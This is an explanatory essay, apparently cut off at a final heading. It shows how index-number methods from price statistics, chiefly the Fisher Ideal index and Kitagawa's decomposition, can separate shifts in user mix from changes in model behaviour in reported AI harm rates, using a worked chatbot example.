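# Separating changes in users from changes in model behaviour in reported harm rates: the Fisher Ideal index

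## Why a harm rate can move when the model has not

The harm rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its conversations, or of its single responses, that a fixed procedure labels harmful. It averages over very different uses. People ask the same model to repair code, draft letters and talk them through a divorce, and harmful replies are far more common in some of these uses than in others. When the mix of uses shifts, the harm rate shifts too, even if the model answers every kind of request exactly as it did before. Statisticians who measure inflation have long faced a similar problem, because a household's spending depends both on prices and on what the household buys. One tool they use to separate the two is the Fisher Ideal index, named after the American economist Irving Fisher. The same arithmetic can separate a change in a model's users from a change in its behaviour if the data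 are good enough.

### What goes into the rate

A harm rate is the number of conversations or responses labelled harmful divided by the number examined. Harmful replies are rare, so the rate is easiest to read per 100,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, computed such rates at OpenAI. They sampled ChatGPT conversations, had a grader check the last reply in each, and divided the number of flagged replies by the number sampled. A grader, the person or model that applies the label, was in this case another OpenAI model with a fixed prompt for each type of harm. The harassment rate for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 was 63.4 per 100,000 replies. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the denominator covers only part of the model's use.

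The unit of the denominator matters as much as its coverage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users rather than the model's replies, but a harm rate can also be calculated per user or per message. If people start sending twice as many harmless messages, the rate per message falls while the rate per user stays the same.

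Now divide the traffic into categories, which are groups of users or queries within which one can compare harm rates over time. Write s for a category's share of all traffic and r for the harm rate inside it. Harmful conversations from category 1 then make up s₁ × r₁ of all conversations, and likewise for the others, so that the overall rate R is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

The shares add up to 1, and together they are the mix. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of categories that covers all the traffic without overlap, even if the categories aren't sensible. It is useful because it separates the users (the shares) from the model's behaviour as the grader records it (the rates).

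### The mix, the behaviour and the measurement

Williams and colleagues list many things that can change the mix of conversations, including new applications, world events, new tools, the seasons, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a company may sample. The effect of such a change on the overall harm rate depends on how much harm rates differ between categories. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions. They found a moderate or severe potential for this in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. At those rates, if one conversation in every hundred moved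 from software to relationships, the overall figure would rise by about seven conversations in 10,000, even though Claude had not changed.

Most readers take a harm rate to measure the model's behaviour within categories. That behaviour changes when a company releases a new version or edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. It can therefore change even when the product name stays the same.

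A new grader or a new definition of harm can also change every r in the equation, even if no reply has changed. When Williams and colleagues compared several models on a set of deliberately difficult test prompts, the scores for GPT-5 first had to be recomputed because OpenAI's graders had changed since it published the originals. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates of mental-health emergencies might change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour changed. It added that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can noticeably alter the reported number. The reported rate can also move by chance, depending on which conversations are sampled.

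Williams and colleagues tracked weekly harm rates for successive versions of GPT-5 and found that the median variation within the life of one version was larger than the median change from one version to the next. For the largest movements, however, the change of version mattered more. The movement within a version may not all come from users, because OpenAI was updating system prompts during the same weeks, as the researchers point out. Chance must also account for some of it. Their sample for GPT-5.2 held about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, so a harm that occurs 20 times in 100,000 would have produced only five or six flagged replies a week.

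Sharma and colleagues faced the same problem over a longer period. In a year of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, they found that the potential for the kind of harm they studied rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The riskiest subjects came to make up a larger share of the conversations, which could explain some of the rise, but the rates within those subjects also rose, so the change in subjects could not explain all of it. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, whereas a new model alone might have caused a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers did not attribute the rise to any single cause.

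### A total that rises while every category improves

This invented example uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A company sorts its chatbot's conversations into three groups: coding, general writing and advice, and personal and emotional conversations. It measures how often they are harmful in two periods, and the second period uses a new version of the model. The grader and the definition of harm stay the same, and the samples are large enough that chance variation is negligible.

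| Category | Share, period 0 | Harm rate per 100,000, period 0 | Share × rate | Share, period 1 | Harm rate per 100,000, period 1 | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 10 | 6 | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| General writing and advice | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 45 | 13.5 |
| Personal and emotional | 10% | 400 | 40 | 20% | 300 | 60 |
| All traffic | 100% | | **61** | 100% | | **77.5** |

The new model has a lower harm rate in every category: 20% lower in coding, 10% lower in general writing and 25% lower in personal conversations. Yet the overall rate rises by 27%, from 61 to 77.5 per 100,000 conversations, because personal conversations have by far the highest harm rate and their share of the traffic doubled. If the company handles ten million conversations in each period, the number of harmful personal conversations rises from 4,000 to 6,000, while the number of harmful conversations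 in the other categories falls by only about 350.

The rise is real because more people received a harmful reply in period 1. The higher figure is the right one for planning crisis support or estimating the total damage, but it is a poor guide to whether the new version was an improvement.

The reverse change is more worrying. If a company's figures went from the second set in the table to the first, it could announce that its harm rate had dropped from 77.5 to 61, even though it had made its model worse in every category.

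Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. Here the two variables are the period and the harm. Karl Pearson described the paradox in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after Edward Simpson, who published a paper on it in 1951. In the early months of Covid-19, for example, a larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, although within every age group the share was larger in China.

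The paradox can occur only if harm rates differ between categories and the categories' shares of traffic change between periods. If the shares stay the same, a fall in every category always lowers the total. The old and new rates must also overlap. In the example, the new rate for personal conversations, 300, is still far above the old rates for coding and writing, so a shift in traffic towards personal conversations can raise the total. If every new rate had been below 10, the lowest old rate, no shift in the mix could have raised the total.

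Full reversals may well be uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations that put their probability at no more than 3% in randomly generated tables, though it adds that the usefulness of this figure depends on whether real data resemble those tables. A milder distortion is easier to produce and probably easier to miss, because the result would not look paradoxical and the company would be pleased with it. Suppose the new model had the same improved rates, but traffic had moved the other way, to 70% coding, 25% general writing and 5% personal conversations. The total would then be 31.85 per 100,000, a fall of 48%, although no category had improved by more than 25%.

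### Counts without a denominator

Much of the public evidence about AI harm consists of incident counts, which, unlike harm rates, have no denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms could double in a year because systems are failing more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because people are using twice as much AI.

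*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the accuracy of such counts by comparing 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports, with California's official records. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision and the miles they drive. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the official records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

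Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, while the number per million miles trended downwards. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents were due to growing deployment rather than growing danger. The inference is plausible, but the trend is weak. If the underlying rate were constant, a slope at least that steep would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

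Outside California, mileage, the denominator, is harder to find. The national crash database doesn't record it, as Axios reported in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and Waymo, the robotaxi company, is the only operator that volunteers its own. Santoro is therefore too generous in calling autonomous vehicles the one field in which the problem "largely does not exist". Mengesha, Owen and colleagues had to estimate the miles from industry figures in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). Reported incidents in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, and a reader who saw only those counts would have concluded that the cars had become almost twice as dangerous. But by their estimate the distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4.

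Mengesha and colleagues attempted the same for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them rose more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%. This estimate deserves much less trust than the one for cars, because the researchers took the improvement directly from OpenAI's figures for how its successive models handled especially challenging conversations, and applied it to ordinary conversations and to every other company's chatbot.

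Even with a denominator, a harm rate still depends on the mix of operators or users it covers. In the figures that Mengesha and colleagues used, Waymo accounted for 68% of the crash reports but only about 49% of the miles. If both numbers are roughly right, a shift of miles from one operator to another would move the national rate without any change in the cars. A chatbot's harm rate similarly depends on its mix of coders, letter-writers and people in distress, which changes from month to month. When its maker reports that the rate rose from 61 to 77.5 per 100,000, a regulator or safety team needs to know how much of the rise is due to changes in the model's behaviour.

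## How price statistics separate price change from a changing basket

The average price of a piece of fruit in a shop, which statisticians call a unit value, is the total spent on fruit divided by the number of pieces sold. A harm rate has the same form, with harmful conversations divided by all conversations. For a single uniform product, a unit value is the natural measure of price. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, define each product's price this way because price multiplied by quantity then equals the money that changed hands. A unit value is unreliable across different products. If apples cost more than oranges and some customers switch from oranges to apples, the average price per piece rises even though the shop has changed no prices.

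### The jump in average pay in April 2020

Wages are prices too, and the average US wage rose in April 2020 even though businesses were closing because of Covid-19. The number of jobs on US payrolls fell by 20.5 million that month, while average hourly earnings in the private sector rose from $28.67 to $30.01, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *The Employment Situation* (2020). Average earnings were 7.9% higher than a year earlier, when they were $27.81.

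Average wages rose because the job losses fell mainly on low-paid workers. Employment in leisure and hospitality, one of the lowest-paid industries, dropped by 47%. *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth* (Rouse and Gimbel, 2021), written for the White House, explains the effect with three imaginary workers who earn $10, $20 and $60 an hour. Their average wage is $30. If the worker on $10 loses her job, the average rises to $40, and if she gets it back a year later, the average falls by 25%, although nobody's hourly pay has changed. For the same reason, Rouse and Gimbel warned in April 2021 that annual wage growth might soon turn negative as low-paid workers returned.

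BLS's Employment Cost Index avoids this problem by averaging pay changes within industries and occupations, keeping the weight of each fixed. On this measure, private-sector wages and salaries rose by 2.9% in the year to June 2020, compared with 3.0% in the year to June 2019, according to BLS's *Employment Cost Index* (2020). The largest rise in compensation (pay plus benefits) in any broad private industry group was 3.6%, in leisure and hospitality itself. The two surveys differ in timing and coverage, but it is hard to attribute a rise of nearly 8% in average pay to raises when no industry group shows even half that increase.

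Howard, Rich and Tracy, in *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, estimated the size of the effect from a household survey that can match the same people a year apart. In their version of the earnings series, annual growth rose by 7 percentage points between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and changes in who was working accounted for 5.3 of those points. People who had lost their jobs by 2020 had earned an average of $18.18 an hour a year earlier, compared with $23.46 for those still at work. The researchers also found that in the two decades before the pandemic, changes in who was working had usually lowered measured growth, by about 0.77 points a year, because new workers tend to start on low pay and retiring workers tend to leave on high pay. This effect was so steady that few people would have noticed it.

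### Old and new baskets at old and new prices

The Employment Cost Index holds the mix fixed, and the choice of which period's mix to hold can matter a good deal. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US GDP figures, shows this with an example of only two goods.

| | Price, period 0 | Quantity, period 0 | Spending, period 0 | Price, period 1 | Quantity, period 1 | Spending, period 1 |
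|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | $0.20 | 10 | $2.00 | $0.25 | 20 | $5.00 |
| Oranges | $0.10 | 30 | $3.00 | $0.20 | 20 | $4.00 |
| All fruit | | 40 | **$5.00** | | 40 | **$9.00** |

Spending rose by 80%. Since shoppers bought 40 pieces of fruit in both periods, the average price per piece also rose by 80%, from 12.5 to 22.5 cents. Part of the increase came from higher prices, as apples went up by 25% and oranges by 100%. The rest came from a shift towards apples, which were the more expensive fruit in both periods.

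Write p for the price of a good and q for the quantity bought, with a subscript for the period, and let Σ mean "add up over all goods". The table then gives four totals:

- Σp₀q₀ = $5.00, the old basket at old prices
- Σp₁q₁ = $9.00, the new basket at new prices
- Σp₁q₀ = $8.50, the old basket at new prices
- Σp₀q₁ = $6.00, the new basket at old prices

Nobody ever paid $8.50 or $6.00, but anyone can work out these bills from the table. The price index that Étienne Laspeyres published in 1871 compares the cost of the old basket in the two periods:

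P_L = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ = 8.50 / 5.00 = 1.700

Hermann Paasche's index, from 1874, does the same with the new basket:

P_P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ = 9.00 / 6.00 = 1.500

So prices rose by either 70% or 50%. The Laspeyres figure is higher because the old basket holds more oranges, whose price doubled, and fewer apples. Diewert and Shimizu regard the two indexes as equally plausible, and conclude that anyone who needs a single number should take an even-handed average of them. The Fisher Ideal index is their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

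P_F = √(P_L × P_P) = √(1.700 × 1.500) = 1.597

Each formula has a counterpart that measures the change in quantities. To get it, swap the p's and the q's, so that the prices stay fixed while the basket changes:

Q_L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = 6.00 / 5.00 = 1.200

Q_P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = 9.00 / 8.50 = 1.059

Q_F = √(Q_L × Q_P) = 1.127

The quantity index is 1.127, even though shoppers bought 40 pieces of fruit each time, because it weights each piece by its price and shoppers switched from oranges to apples. Since the number of pieces was constant, the index measures only the change in the mix. Fisher's formulas therefore split the 80% rise in the average price into a factor of 1.597 for prices and a factor of 1.127 for the mix, which multiply to 1.800.

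### The reversal tests

Fisher tested whether index formulas gave sensible results. His time reversal test requires the index from period 1 back to period 0 to be the reciprocal of the index from period 0 to period 1. If prices double and then halve, the two index values should multiply to 1.

The Laspeyres index fails the time reversal test, which requires the backward index to be the reciprocal of the forward index. The forward index is 1.700, so the backward index should be 1 / 1.700 = 0.588. But the Laspeyres index uses the starting period's basket, which is period 1's when the calculation runs backwards, so the result is Σp₀q₁ / Σp₁q₁ = 6.00 / 9.00 = 0.667. Multiplying the forward and backward indexes gives 1.133, which implies 13% inflation even though prices have returned to their original levels.

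The backward Laspeyres index is the reciprocal of the forward Paasche index, and the backward Paasche index, Σp₀q₀ / Σp₁q₀, is the reciprocal of the forward Laspeyres index. This is why Fisher's formula passes:

backward P_F = √((1 / P_P) × (1 / P_L)) = 1 / P_F

The proof also shows why Fisher's index needs a geometric mean. The ordinary average of the two price indexes is 1.600 going forward and 0.627 going back, which multiply to 1.004 instead of 1. The error is small here, but there is an error whenever the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes differ. Diewert and Shimizu note that the geometric mean is the only symmetric average of the two that passes the test and also doubles when both indexes double.

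A formula passes the factor reversal test if its price index times its quantity index equals the total change in spending, V = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₀. The quantity index uses the same formula as the price index, with the p's and q's swapped. The Laspeyres formulas fail the test because they give 1.700 × 1.200 = 2.040, while spending rose only by a factor of 1.800. The product is too high because both indices put heavy weight on whatever was large in period 0.

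To see that Fisher's formula passes, pair each Laspeyres index with a Paasche index. One of the bills that nobody paid cancels in each product:

P_L × Q_P = (Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀) = V

P_P × Q_L = (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁) × (Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) = V

Multiplying the two lines together shows that the product of all four indexes is V². P_F × Q_F is the square root of that product, so it equals V exactly.

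These lines also show that a Laspeyres price index paired with a Paasche quantity index gives an exact split, as does the opposite pairing, so Fisher's formula isn't required. BEA used a Laspeyres quantity index and a Paasche-type price index until 1996. But each pairing measures prices with one period's basket and quantities with the other period's prices, and the result depends on which pairing one chooses. In the example, prices account for a factor of either 1.700 or 1.500.

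Diewert and Shimizu cite Wolfgang Eichhorn's 1978 proof that, with two or more goods, spending in each period cannot always be written as a price level that depends only on prices times a quantity level that depends only on quantities. The fruit example shows why. If it could, the new basket would cost the same multiple of the old one at any set of prices, but it costs 1.200 times as much at the old prices and 1.059 times as much at the new prices. Any split of a change in spending therefore requires choosing how to weight the two periods, and Fisher's index treats them alike.

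Fisher went further, arguing in a 1920 debate among American statisticians and then in *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922) that the tests pointed to one ideal formula for every purpose. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s*, report that only Correa Walsh supported him among the leading authorities in the 1920 debate. The mathematics has held up well, and Diewert and Shimizu list 21 tests that together single out Fisher's formula. Whether it is ideal still depends on which tests one accepts. Time reversal is hard to reject, but factor reversal is easier to do without, because a statistician who needs only a price index can divide the change in spending by it and call the result the quantity index. Factor reversal matters more to someone who wants to publish both indexes and treat them in the same way.

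### The economic argument and its assumption

Economists later found a different justification, based on the cost of living. In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs defined a true cost-of-living index as the ratio of the lowest costs of reaching the same standard of living at two sets of prices. A household that can still buy its old basket can keep its old standard of living, but may be able to do so for less by replacing oranges with apples. The Laspeyres index is therefore an upper limit on the rise in the cost of the old standard. By similar reasoning, the Paasche index is a lower limit on the rise in the cost of the new one. Konüs proved that for some standard of living between the old and the new, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche figures. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, considers this a fairly strong argument for Fisher's average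 when the two figures are close.

For decades economists treated the true index as an abstraction. Triplett explains in *Economic Theory and BEA's Alternative Quantity and Price Indexes* that to calculate it, they would have had to know how readily consumers replace each good with every other. In 1976 Diewert showed that certain formulas, including Fisher's, can be calculated without this information and still exactly equal the true index for a household whose preferences follow a flexible equation, one that can closely approximate any smooth preferences near a given point. He called these formulas superlative.

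The argument for two goods takes only a few lines. Suppose that x apples and y oranges give a household a standard of living u, where

u² = ax² + 2bxy + cy²

and a, b and c are unknown numbers that describe its tastes. A household that minimises its costs buys fruit until the price of each kind is proportional to the benefit of one more piece. It follows that the price of an apple, as a fraction of total spending, equals (ax + by) / u², and the price of an orange equals (bx + cy) / u². Put these into the quantity indexes and write B for ax₀x₁ + b(x₀y₁ + x₁y₀) + cy₀y₁. Then

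Q_L = B / u₀² and Q_P = u₁² / B

so that Q_F = √(Q_L × Q_P) = u₁ / u₀

B cancels, which also removes a, b and c. Fisher's quantity index equals the change in the standard of living, and we can calculate it without estimating the household's tastes.

The result assumes that the household minimises its costs, has the same tastes in both periods, and would buy fruit in the same proportions if it had more to spend. Diewert concedes that real consumers are unlikely to fit this model completely, and mentions the objection that they may not have consistent preferences. He replies that people tend to buy more of a product when its price falls sharply and less when it rises, which a fixed-basket index ignores. That seems a fair defence for groceries. But people don't choose what to ask a chatbot so as to minimise harmful replies, so the case for using Fisher's formula on harm rates has to rest on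 the reversal tests.

For consumer prices, the choice of basket usually matters much less than in the fruit example. *Introducing the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Greenlees and Jackman, 2003) reviews three earlier studies of American spending, which estimated that a Laspeyres index overstated the rise in the cost of living by between 0.1% and 0.27% a year. Over twenty years, this is still enough to matter for a pension or a tax threshold.

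### The Törnqvist index

The main rival to Fisher's formula among the superlative indexes is the Törnqvist index, which averages the logarithms of price changes. If s₀ and s₁ are a good's shares of total spending in the two periods, then

ln P_T = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Diewert and Shimizu describe how the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil justified the weights. He imagined drawing a dollar of spending at random and noting how much the price of the good it bought had changed. The chance of drawing a given good is its share of spending. Because the dollar could come from either period, Theil averaged the good's shares in the two periods.

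In the fruit example, apples have an average share of 47.8% and oranges 52.2%, and the Törnqvist price index is 1.598, almost the same as Fisher's 1.597. Diewert shows that the best-known superlative formulas give similar results as long as prices and quantities don't change too much, so the choice between them rarely matters in practice. The Törnqvist index also passes the time reversal test, because swapping the two periods changes the sign of each logarithm and leaves the average shares unchanged.

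The Törnqvist index narrowly fails factor reversal. Its quantity index for the fruit is 1.127, and before rounding, the price and quantity indexes multiply to 1.8004 instead of 1.8000. Triplett calls the exact split a major advantage of Fisher's formula, and adds that its two components make it easier to see why the index has moved. For harm rates, a Törnqvist index cannot be calculated if a category has no harmful conversations in one of the periods, because zero has no logarithm. Fisher's formula still works as long as the totals are above zero.

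### When the good itself changes

All these formulas assume that an apple in period 1 is the same as an apple in period 0. They correct for changes in which goods people buy, but they can't detect changes in the quality of a good that keeps its name. If a laptop costs $800 this year and its successor costs $900 but has twice the memory, an index that matches them by name shows a price rise of 12.5%, even though some or all of the extra $100 paid for the added memory.

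The two problems are easy to confuse because the boundary between them depends on how finely the statistician sorts the goods. If all apples are recorded as one good and shoppers move from a cheap variety to an expensive one, the unit value for apples rises and the formulas count this as a price increase. If each variety had its own entry, the same shift would correctly appear in the quantity index. Fisher's formula corrects only for changes in the mix of listed goods, so any change in the mix within a good enters the price index.

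In the traditional matched-model method, price collectors specify each product in detail and price exactly the same one in the next period. BEA considers this reliable for fairly standardised products, but less accurate when quality, prices and market shares change quickly. New products then have no earlier price to match, and old ones disappear from the shops. If a manufacturer changes its prices only when it brings out a new model, comparing only matched models will miss the change.

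Statisticians can instead estimate what the difference in quality is worth. One way is to take the value of each feature from manufacturers or price-comparison websites, as BLS does for computers in its consumer price index. Another is hedonic regression, which estimates the value of features from the prices of many models at once. A simple version for laptops is

ln p = k + m × memory + v × speed + d × D

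where D is 0 for laptops sold in period 0 and 1 for those sold in period 1. The regression finds the values of k, m, v and d that best fit the prices. The coefficients m and v capture what buyers pay for memory and speed, and d captures the change in price between the periods for a laptop with the same features. The quality-adjusted price index is then e raised to the power d. If a regression of this kind put the value of the extra memory at $150, the $900 laptop would be equivalent to a $750 version of the old one, and the price rise of 12.5% would become a fall of about 6%.

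BEA made hedonic indexes for computers in the 1980s and early 1990s, and later for semiconductors, software, telephone switching equipment and photocopiers. It reports that both the regression and valuing features separately have proved more accurate than matched models when products change rapidly, though no method is perfect in every situation. A regression can adjust only for recorded features, and the same limit applies to conversations. If people start to bring more acute crises to a chatbot and its maker still files these conversations under "personal and emotional", the harm rate in that category may rise, and an index formula would count the rise as a change in the model.

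### Official use

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has used Fisher's formula for its main measures of real GDP and prices since 1996. To measure growth from 2014 to 2015, for example, it weights quantities by the prices of both years. It then chain-links the annual changes, multiplying them together to form a long series. Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which tended to understate growth before that year and overstate it afterwards. Whenever BEA moved the base year, about every five years, it had to revise its past growth figures. But under the new method, the inflation-adjusted components of GDP no longer add up exactly to the total. The formula can also fail for items that may be negative, such as changes in inventories, because it could require the square root of a negative number.

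The best-known American inflation figure, the consumer price index for all urban consumers, still uses a fixed basket that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates once a year. The index for 2023 used spending patterns from 2021. Since 2002 BLS has also published a chained version based on the Törnqvist formula, and since 2017 the federal government has used it to adjust tax brackets for inflation. According to BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index*, the two indexes differed by an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2023, with the chained index usually lower.

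The chained index uses a formula that requires data on current spending as well as current prices. Because the spending surveys take time to process, BLS publishes preliminary figures and finalises them 10 to 12 months later. A company that logs its own traffic should know its mix much sooner. Sampling error is harder to avoid. The theory treats prices and spending shares as known, but BLS estimates them from samples, some of them small, for 7,776 combinations of product and area. Cage and colleagues considered using only national figures, which would have reduced the noise but hidden some of the switching between goods that the index was supposed to capture. They kept the fine detail after simulations on historical data showed that the overall index changed surprisingly little under different designs.

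## Splitting a harm rate with the Fisher formula

The invented chatbot's harm rate rose from 61 to 77.5 per 100,000 conversations, although the new model had a lower rate in every category. Fisher's formula can divide that rise between the model and its users because a harm rate is calculated like a shopping bill. A bill is the sum of each good's price times its quantity, and the overall harm rate is the sum of each category's harm rate times its share of conversations. A category's rate corresponds to a price because it is the average harm per conversation of that kind.

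| Price statistics | Harm rates |
|---|---|
| Price of a good, p | Harm rate within a category, r |
| Quantity bought, q | Category's share of the traffic, s |
| Total bill, Σpq | Overall harm rate, R = Σsr |
| Price index | Behaviour index |
| Quantity index | Mix index |
| Better laptop under the same name | Riskier queries under the same label |

As with the laptop, the formula can't detect a change in what a label covers. If the queries within a category become riskier, or the grader becomes stricter, the formula counts this as worse behaviour by the model. The calculations below therefore assume that the grader and the kind of conversation in each category are the same in both periods.

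### The behaviour index and the mix index

Write R(a, b) for the harm rate of period a's model on period b's mix. The company observes R(0, 0) = 61 and R(1, 1) = 77.5. The other two combinations are cross rates, which pair one period's model with the other period's users:

- R(1, 0) = 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.1 × 300 = 48.3, the new model on the old mix
- R(0, 1) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 400 = 100, the old model on the new mix

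These correspond to the two fruit bills that nobody paid. The second assumes that the old model would have handled the extra personal conversations no better or worse than it handled the earlier ones. A company that still has the old model can check this by running that model on the new prompts.

There are now two ways to measure the change in the model. On the old mix, the new model's rate is 48.3 / 61 = 0.792 times the old model's, which is the Laspeyres index. On the new mix it is 77.5 / 100 = 0.775 times, which is the Paasche index. Fisher's formula takes their geometric mean:

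behaviour index = √[R(1, 0) / R(0, 0) × R(1, 1) / R(0, 1)] = √(0.792 × 0.775) = 0.783

The mix index holds the model fixed and changes the users, again in both possible ways:

mix index = √[R(0, 1) / R(0, 0) × R(1, 1) / R(1, 0)] = √(1.639 × 1.605) = 1.622

As in the fruit example, multiplying the two indexes cancels the cross rates and leaves the total change:

behaviour index × mix index = R(1, 1) / R(0, 0) = 77.5 / 61 = 1.270

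The new model thus lowered the harm rate by about 22%, and the change in users raised it by about 62%. These percentages don't add up to the total rise of 27%, because the underlying factors multiply.

The choice of formula matters little in this example. The Laspeyres index can also be written as an average of the changes in the separate categories, weighted by each category's part in the old total:

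R(1, 0) / R(0, 0) = (6/61) × 0.80 + (15/61) × 0.90 + (40/61) × 0.75 = 0.792

The Paasche index averages the same three ratios with weights of 5%, 15% and 80%, the categories' shares of R(0, 1). Any other mix would also give an average of these ratios, so the behaviour index must lie between 0.75 and 0.90. The conclusion that the model improved therefore doesn't depend on Fisher's weights.

Shares of traffic always add up to 1, so neither index can register growth in the service itself. The total number of harmful conversations needs a third factor, the volume of traffic. Suppose that the chatbot handled ten million conversations in period 0 and fifteen million in period 1. The number of harmful ones would rise from 6,100 to 11,625, a factor of 1.906, which splits into

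1.5 (volume) × 1.622 (mix) × 0.783 (behaviour) = 1.906

The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) uses a similar three-way split for American energy consumption, with indexes for the level of activity, the structure of the economy and energy intensity, which is the energy used per unit of activity. In this harm example, where harm nearly doubled, a company that published only the behaviour index would leave out most of what happened to the public.

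### Differences instead of ratios

A safety team may prefer an answer in conversations per 100,000. Diewert and Fox (2017), in *The Difference Approach to Productivity Measurement and Exact Indicators*, observe that business and accounting writers also tend to favour differences over ratios. Diewert (2005), in *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios*, traces this branch of the theory to Bennet and Montgomery in the 1920s. Bennet's version, from 1920, uses the same four rates as Fisher's but subtracts where Fisher divides, and takes an ordinary average:

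behaviour effect = ½[(48.3 − 61) + (77.5 − 100)] = ½(−12.7 − 22.5) = −17.6

mix effect = ½[(100 − 61) + (77.5 − 48.3)] = ½(39.0 + 29.2) = +34.1

The two effects add up to the observed rise of 16.5 per 100,000.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published the same split in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates, between two populations. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula, which works category by category:

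behaviour effect = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × (r₁ − r₀)

mix effect = Σ ½(r₀ + r₁) × (s₁ − s₀)

For the chatbot, this gives the first two columns of figures below.

| Category | Behaviour effect | Mix effect | Mix effect relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −1.1 | −0.9 | +6.0 |
| General writing and advice | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Personal and emotional | −15.0 | +35.0 | +28.1 |
| All traffic | **−17.6** | **+34.1** | **+34.1** |

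The behaviour column shows that most of the improvement came from personal conversations. The first mix column is misleading because it shows the decline in coding lowering the harm rate by 0.9, although coding is the safest category and its smaller share made the overall mix riskier. The last column corrects this by subtracting the average overall rate, 69.25, from each category's average rate before multiplying by the change in share. The total stays the same because the changes in share add up to zero. A company that publishes contributions by category should use the corrected column so that readers don't conclude that losing its safest users lowered the harm rate.

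Kitagawa also described a three-part version. It measures both effects from the starting point, giving −12.7 for behaviour and +39.0 for the mix, and reports the remaining −9.8 as a separate interaction. The interaction is negative here because traffic moved into the category where the rate fell furthest, so the lower rate also applied to the additional personal conversations. The two-part version adds half of the interaction to each effect.

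Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and rates, so an organisation can release them without exposing individual records. This is a considerable advantage for chatbot logs. An outside researcher could reproduce the whole split from a table with three rows.

Ratios are better than differences for comparing harms of very different frequency, or two models with different starting rates. They also don't change under a common grading defect, in which the grader misses the same share of harmful replies in every category and both periods. If the grader had caught only half of them, all four rates would be half as large and the indexes would still be 0.783 and 1.622, but Bennet's effects would shrink to −8.8 and +17.05. Diewert and Fox raise a related problem with money, whose value changes over time, and suggest adjusting all prices for general inflation before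 taking differences, but there is no such adjustment for a grader whose standards drift.

Differences are better than indices for planning, since a crisis team needs to know how many more conversations to expect. They are also better when rates are close to zero. If a rare harm goes from 0.2 to 0.6 per 100,000, an index of 3.0 is accurate but alarming, while a difference of 0.4 means four more cases per million conversations. Fisher's formula fails if the new model eliminates the harm, because R(1, 0) and R(1, 1) are then both zero and the mix index requires dividing zero by zero. Bennet's formula still works, and gives −80.5 for behaviour and +19.5 for the mix in the running example. The behaviour effect is larger in size than the original rate of 61 because the old model would have caused more harm with the new users. It would be sensible to publish both indices and differences for common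 harms, and only differences for very rare ones.

### The precedent in energy statistics

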